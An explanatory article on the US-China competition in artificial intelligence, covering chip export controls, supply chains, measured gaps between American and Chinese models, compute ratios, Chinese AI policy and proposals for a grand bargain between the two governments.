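# The US-China race in artificial intelligence and proposals for a grand bargain

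## What are the AI race and the grand bargain?

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies in the two countries make nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Each country also has things the other needs. American firms design the specialised chips that train and run the models, and Washington restricts their sale. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking, and makes a large share of the world's manufactured goods. A grand bargain would be an agreement in which the two governments exchange concessions in several areas at once, such as trade, chips and restraint in AI. They have not made one, and its proponents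 disagree about what each side should give.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a large neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights or parameters, store what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at them. Developers first gather and clean a huge body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by showing it good answers, rewarding it for responses that people prefer, and setting it mathematics and coding problems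 that a computer can mark. Finally, they add the parts that turn the model into a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Keeping the weights private does not protect a model entirely, because other developers can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Open weights and distillation both spread AI abilities across borders without any shipment of chips.

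Building the original model, by contrast, takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run took about 10²⁶ calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Yet the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of compute spending on research and development at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models account for much of the rest.

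The chips sit in data centres, which need a great deal of power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and need as much electricity as a city the size of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American power generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. This is one reason so few countries can compete at the frontier on their own soil.

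Researchers are the most mobile input. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, cite a Georgetown University study which found that 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States from 2010 to 2021 were born abroad. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

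### Why chips became the point of control

Most of what goes into an AI model, including datasets, algorithms and weights, can be copied and shared for almost nothing, which makes it hard to confine. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which likens compute to uranium, gives four reasons why chips are different. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs industrial cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production, so a few governments can restrict the supply.

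Washington had already acted by then. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, placed computing among the "force multipliers" of the whole technology sector. In the same speech he set the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that Commerce Department officials repeated a month later when they explained their new rules, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records. Those rules, of 7 October 2022, were the first broad US export controls on AI chips for China. (Export controls are government rules that ban or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers.)

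The official grounds for the export controls were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. But an official quoted in the release mentioned China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the controls had a second purpose from the start.

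Controlling chips gives only limited control over AI. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Smuggling also makes buyers harder to exclude than the theory suggests. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equal to roughly a third of China's total compute had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025.

### Where the chips come from

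An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. American companies design most of these chips. Nvidia's chips provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own. A factory needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus, to print such a design on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the research site MacroPolo.

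The factory almost always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make most of this memory. Memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, and all three suppliers were effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package.

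China is strongest at the two ends of the supply chain. It controls much of the world's capacity for processing rare earths, as Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, notes. It also has about 25% of the market for packaging and testing chips, against 20% for the United States, according to MacroPolo. That share overstates China's role in packaging AI chips, because TSMC does the critical work. Between the two ends, China is building its own chain around Huawei, whose designs made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but it still depends on foreign lithography equipment.

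Washington therefore cannot offer or withhold the whole supply chain alone. It needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, and all of them need Chinese materials.

### Three meanings of "race"

People use the word "race" for at least three contests, and a policy that helps a country in one of them can hurt it in another.

In its most dramatic sense, the race is to be first to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" differently, as its name for all AI.) The idea that this race has a finish line rests on the possibility that AI systems take over AI research. Progress could then speed up sharply, and a lead of a few months might become one that nobody can close. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration before 2030 plausible, but also a slowdown. A government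 confident of the acceleration would want a great deal in return for dropping out.

Others mean the widest adoption. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, describing the American objective as maximising the "tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this measures market share. The two senses conflict most plainly over chip sales. When a Chinese company buys American chips, the United States gains a customer in the adoption race but strengthens a rival in the race to superintelligence. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to *sell* advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

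The remaining sense is military advantage through better intelligence, cyber-operations, logistics and weapons. Having the best model does not guarantee this advantage. Buchanan and Collins recall that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, then suffered in the Second because Germany had learned to use it better.

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a companion piece to *The Real AI Race*, divides the race more finely, into five contests: innovation, national security, the economy, the global technology ecosystem and a "race to the bottom", which usually means rivals cutting corners on safety to keep up. It concludes that the United States may have a narrow lead in innovation but is in a far more precarious position in the other four.

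Some critics reject the word "race" altogether. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that it comes from a winner-takes-all view of innovation that fits AI badly. This objection is strong when applied to adoption, since two countries can both gain from wide use of AI, but it is weaker if whoever builds superintelligence first would gain lasting power.

### What a grand bargain would exchange

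The case for a package deal rests on the two sides' different strengths. Neither can match a concession on chips with an equal concession on chips, so it has to offer something in another field. There is also some reason to hurry. Zhang points out that each time one side uses its leverage, the other has more reason to reduce its dependence, which weakens the leverage: chip controls have sped up China's search for domestic substitutes, and restrictions on rare earths give other countries the same incentive.

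Most proposals come down to one of three trades:

- Markets and shared benefits for the frontier: China leaves frontier AI to the United States and its partners, which in return open their markets to Chinese goods and give China a share of AI's benefits.
- Chips for safety: the United States eases its chip controls, and China makes AI safety commitments.
- Mutual restraint: the United States limits its own frontier AI development, and China does the same.

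The entente strategy is a version of the trade in markets and benefits in which a coalition of democracies first secures the lead in AI, then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they stop competing. The order matters because the offer is more attractive to a country that no longer expects to catch up.

Any of these agreements would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Each would also have to withstand the threat of breakout, in which a party abandons the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain a decisive lead. Who bears more of that risk depends on the agreement. Under chips for safety, the United States would, because China could break its promises after receiving hardware that would be hard to take back. Under a trade of markets for the frontier, China would, because the United States could restore a tariff in a day, while China might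 need years to catch up once it had stopped building frontier models. Mutual restraint would divide the risk more evenly, but both countries would have to trust their own ability to detect a hidden training project.

The phrase "AI grand bargain" can also mean a deal between the US government and the American technology industry. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, propose such a deal in their *Foreign Affairs* essay of that name. The government would help companies obtain electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. The companies would help the government use AI in national security work and keep the technology from undermining democracy. The deal is meant to help the United States beat China, which makes it nearly the opposite of a bargain with Beijing.

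### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

- 2017: China published a national AI plan, with the aim of leading the world in the field by 2030.
- October 2022: the United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. It tightened them in 2023, and partly loosened them in 2025 after a further restriction that spring.
- July 2025: the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with the subtitle "Winning the Race". Werbach contrasts it with the Biden administration's view of AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win.
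- Autumn 2025: the two governments agreed a trade truce that suspended some tariffs and export controls.
- May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing.
- September 2026: they met in Washington.
- 19 November 2026: they met in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

The outcomes of the Beijing and Washington meetings included an agreement to improve communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Their dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, and Ng expected the two leaders to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in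 December.

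## How far ahead is the United States, and in what?

The United States leads China by a few months in the AI models that companies offer to the public and has seven to nine times as much computing power. China leads in electricity and industrial robots. All these figures depend on how analysts measure them, and published estimates of the lead in models range from a couple of weeks to ten months.

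### The gap between models

Analysts can measure the gap between two sides' AI models in months by giving the models the same tests and finding how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

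The lag depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi on 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time. The lag that day was 52 days. By 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, it had grown to 64 days, and it will keep growing by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi and 177 days behind the closed frontier.

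The size of the gap depends even more on the test than on the day. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Government testers have rated Chinese models much less favorably. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

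CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

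The two models were level in some subjects, and both solved 96% of the problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. DeepSeek's model scored lower on tasks for which DeepSeek had not reported results: translating software from one programming language to another (44% against 78%), cybersecurity challenges (32% against 71%) and abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). Some of these tests are private, so developers cannot train on them, even by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

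CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its finding also fits its earlier ones. For example, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but still behind the leading American models.

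Cybersecurity is the field with the most careful measurements. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan over many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

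Kimi K3, released in July 2026, tested all these estimates. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which describes his report, puts the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.

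A week after the release, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let an intruder run any program, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what these models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

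China had therefore caught up in some general rankings but not on the hardest practical tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that China was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

The figure that news reports quote most often, a gap of 2.7%, is the least informative. It comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and is based on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, which is 2.7% of a score of about 1,450 (Fortune, 2026). The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which corresponds to about 85% of votes. The narrowing shows that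 ordinary users can now barely tell the models apart, but the gap on difficult work could still be large.

| Source | Date | Test | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, on the AI Index | March 2026 | Users' votes | Dola-Seed 2.0 | 39 points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
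| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### What public comparisons miss

All these estimates use model release dates. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. If Anthropic ran a model internally for three months before selling it, while Moonshot released its equivalent at once, a public lag of three months would be a real lag of six. Chinese developers may also hold models back, though a company trying to catch up and win customers has less reason to. Unreleased models matter most in a race to superintelligence, because a company can use them in its own research long before anyone outside can test them.

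The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. In May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of four months behind the frontier on its general index, a gap of 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier moves faster, a four-month lag will amount to more points. There is some sign that the frontier is speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and above the trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

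The lag hardly matters for some purposes, because a model only has to be good enough for the task. In the same issue, Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

### Computing power

AI chips differ so much in strength that a simple count would mislead. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would do the same work. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, supply the figures for a comparison of the two countries' main chip designers. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, does half the work of an H100 and about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300, so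 a B300 is worth about 3.5 H100s. If every chip were its maker's best:

- Nvidia: 6 million × 3.5 = 21 million H100-equivalents
- Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.5 = 0.75 million H100-equivalents

These rounded figures give a ratio of 28 to 1, and Somala and Bye put it at roughly 25 to 1.

This ratio compares companies, and comparing countries requires knowing where the chips go. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output stays there, the United States would get 15.1 million H100-equivalents. If no Nvidia chips reached China, the national ratio would be 20 to 1. If 5% reached it, legally or through smuggling, China would have 1.05 million on top of Huawei's 0.75 million, and the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1. The 5% is an illustrative assumption, and the calculation leaves out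 all other chip designers in both countries. One per cent of Nvidia's output equals more than a quarter of Huawei's, so even small shipments to China would change the national ratio substantially.

The published estimates for the two countries are close to the lower ratio. Bogaart and colleagues give China about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, which makes the American advantage about 7:1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts it at roughly 7:1, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9:1. The method of converting chips into H100 equivalents can produce differences this large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, value a B300 at only 2.5 H100s, which would cut the ratio between Nvidia and Huawei from 28:1 to 20:1.

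Cottier and Bye also estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity it can use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it contains. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s (with a margin of error from 36,000 to 141,000). The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

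Huawei's output depends on the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Chinese company that makes its chips. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B.

National totals count the chips in a country, whoever uses them. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and perhaps 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for that year in the example above. A ratio of 7 to 1 or 9 to 1 may therefore overstate the American advantage in the computing power that companies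 can use, at least while Chinese firms can keep renting.

The gap is even wider in private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to the AI Index figures in The Next Web (2026). But the Chinese figure leaves out a lot. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out that the Chinese government also invests in favoured industries through state guidance funds, which complicates the comparison.

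### Why the models are closer than the chips

The amount of new computing power the world installs each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024. If China's total computing power grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years. Chinese models, however, are only months behind American ones.

Following takes less computing than leading, because a follower who knows what worked can skip many of the experiments and abandoned models that take up much of a leader's research computing. National chip totals also include the chips that serve customers. China can therefore build a competitive model without matching the total American stock, as long as one developer has enough chips.

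Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the leader. A developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it needs accounts with the rival more than it needs chips. The White House alleges in memorandum NSTM-4 that Chinese developers copy American models this way.

It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Thezvi describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled", closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, and probably better on benchmarks than in practical use. That is roughly what one would expect from distillation, since a model trained on another model's answers learns how to respond more readily than it gains the broad knowledge that pre-training gives. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at breaking into software. Publicly sold American models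 have safeguards against such requests, so there are fewer answers to copy. But Kimi K3 could also have done badly because Moonshot paid less attention to cybersecurity.

When DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, every other Chinese developer can study the model and build on it. American companies can too, but they have become more secretive about their own work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose it. Open publication therefore now does more to help Chinese developers keep up with each other than to pass American methods to China.

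### Electricity, researchers, robots and adoption

Epoch AI's figures for data centres imply that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says that China's building programme could help it narrow the gap in AI. This is plausible, but power is of little use to AI without chips, and China is currently short of them. Its surplus electricity mainly allows it to run less efficient chips. The surplus would be much more useful if Washington relaxed its export controls or SMIC improved its production.

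The United States still attracts many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones, who come for the salaries and, as Wang notes, the computing power. But the flow of AI talent into the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and produces 23.2% of its AI publications, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, which suggests they matter more on average.

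China's lead in industrial robots is as large as the American lead in computing power. China installed about 295,000 robots in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the United States. CIW puts China's share of the world total at 54%. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figure is a better measure of factory automation than of AI. But a country with many automated factories has more places to use better AI, and more data and engineers to do it with.

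Adoption of AI software is harder to compare. American companies have far more chips to run models for customers, but Chinese developers charge less. AISI paid about $85 for one simulated network attack with either of two Claude models, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese models did not get as far in the attack as the best Claude model tested, but many customers do not need the best model. CAISI found a smaller difference in cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a small American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

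### Which leads are likely to last

The American lead looks most durable in computing power, as long as export controls stay in place. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. Huawei plans a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips, with larger chips, simpler arithmetic and systems that link 8,192 chips, compared with Nvidia's 72. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia may do this two years earlier. China is unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

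The US lead in models shrank and then more or less stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has since "broadly held". It finds that the Chinese model, from this autumn, performs about as well as the American one, from June.

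Some observers expect the gap to widen. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as a result. This is a forecast, and the measures are too recent to have shown much effect.

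A deeper reason to expect a wider gap, according to Parrack, is that as AI systems take over more AI research, a country with nine times the computing power can run more of these artificial researchers and more experiments. A lead in chips would then turn into a lead in models in a way it has not so far. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep competing with each other. But at a ratio of 9 to 1, China's entire stock would only equal that of an American company with a ninth of US chips.

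America's lead in attracting researchers is weakening most clearly. China's advantages in electricity and robots should last for years, because power stations and factories take a long time to build and neither depends on a supplier that Washington can easily cut off.

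## Are the two countries racing for the same thing?

The more China wants frontier AI, the more it would ask in return for giving it up. Its published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy and hardly mention superintelligence. But several leading Chinese AI companies want to build very powerful general systems, and the government could decide to back them.

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI, perhaps quickly.

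### The case for a single decisive race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the value of a technological lead, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, when by his estimate the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI research sped up sharply.

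Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome even the nuclear weapons that would normally protect the weaker country. He thought better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

He predicted that the Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI", though he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms or model weights. He also wanted a long American lead for the sake of safety, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would give the United States time to slow down and check its systems.

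Critics dispute several steps of this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work, long enough for a short lead to disappear.

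These objections make a decisive advantage less likely, but they cannot rule it out, because nobody has seen what superintelligence can do. A government that sees even a modest chance of permanent defeat may decide to race.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, but its idea of winning differs from Aschenbrenner's. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan is to achieve dominance by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. Some of the president's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of its imminent arrival "a distraction". Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. But Rendall and colleagues observe that his government has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which is odd if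 the goal is to win a race to superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, but the 2025 plan relied on private companies instead.

### What Chinese policy aims at

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He described China as racing instead to make models cheaper to run, to get people and companies to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

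China's main policy document is the "AI Plus" guideline, which its cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. It covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". News reports sometimes exaggerate the 2030 target. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as bringing AI into 90% of the economy, which would be much harder than reaching 90% for devices and agents. The guideline does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer.

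China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times and devotes a chapter to computing power, but it mentions general AI only once, in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this translation.

Analysts disagree about how much this line means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that China's AI plans have used the same Chinese phrase since 2017, and that it is better translated as "general-purpose" AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. On either reading the commitment is weak, because the plan commits China only to exploring the technology,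 with no target or date, whereas AI Plus has numerical targets for specific years.

China has good domestic reasons to emphasize using AI. It has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people, so it will need machines to do more of the work, and VandeHei links its interest in robots to this. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These inventions made countries rich over decades as they spread, and no country won by having them first.

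Spending figures also support this. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and according to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

In January 2026, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* that the two countries are "not converging on the same path to AI leadership". According to the essay's subtitle in Foreign Affairs, neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

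### Choice or shortage?

China's reasons for putting adoption first are much less clear. Chan cites Beijing's priorities and a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls such arguments "self-serving" because they favour the kinds of AI in which China is strong, though the arguments could still be right.

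If China puts adoption first by choice, it would give up less in a bargain that left the frontier to others, and might accept fairly little in return. It might accept even less if Chinese leaders agreed with Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist who expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, according to an introduction to his *China's AI Strategy*. But if China is holding back only because it lacks chips, a deal that supplied them could start the race it was meant to prevent.

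Beijing's treatment of American chips is some evidence that its approach to AI is a choice. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying it. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. A government trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible would be unlikely to turn away the best chips on offer, but a government planning for a longer race might accept weaker models for a few years to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

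China is certainly trying to build up its semiconductor industry. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in which Huawei coordinates chip factories and equipment makers with state support. Chips are equally useful for adoption and for superintelligence, so the programme doesn't show which one China is pursuing, but it could let China change its aim more quickly later.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

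Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing toward superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

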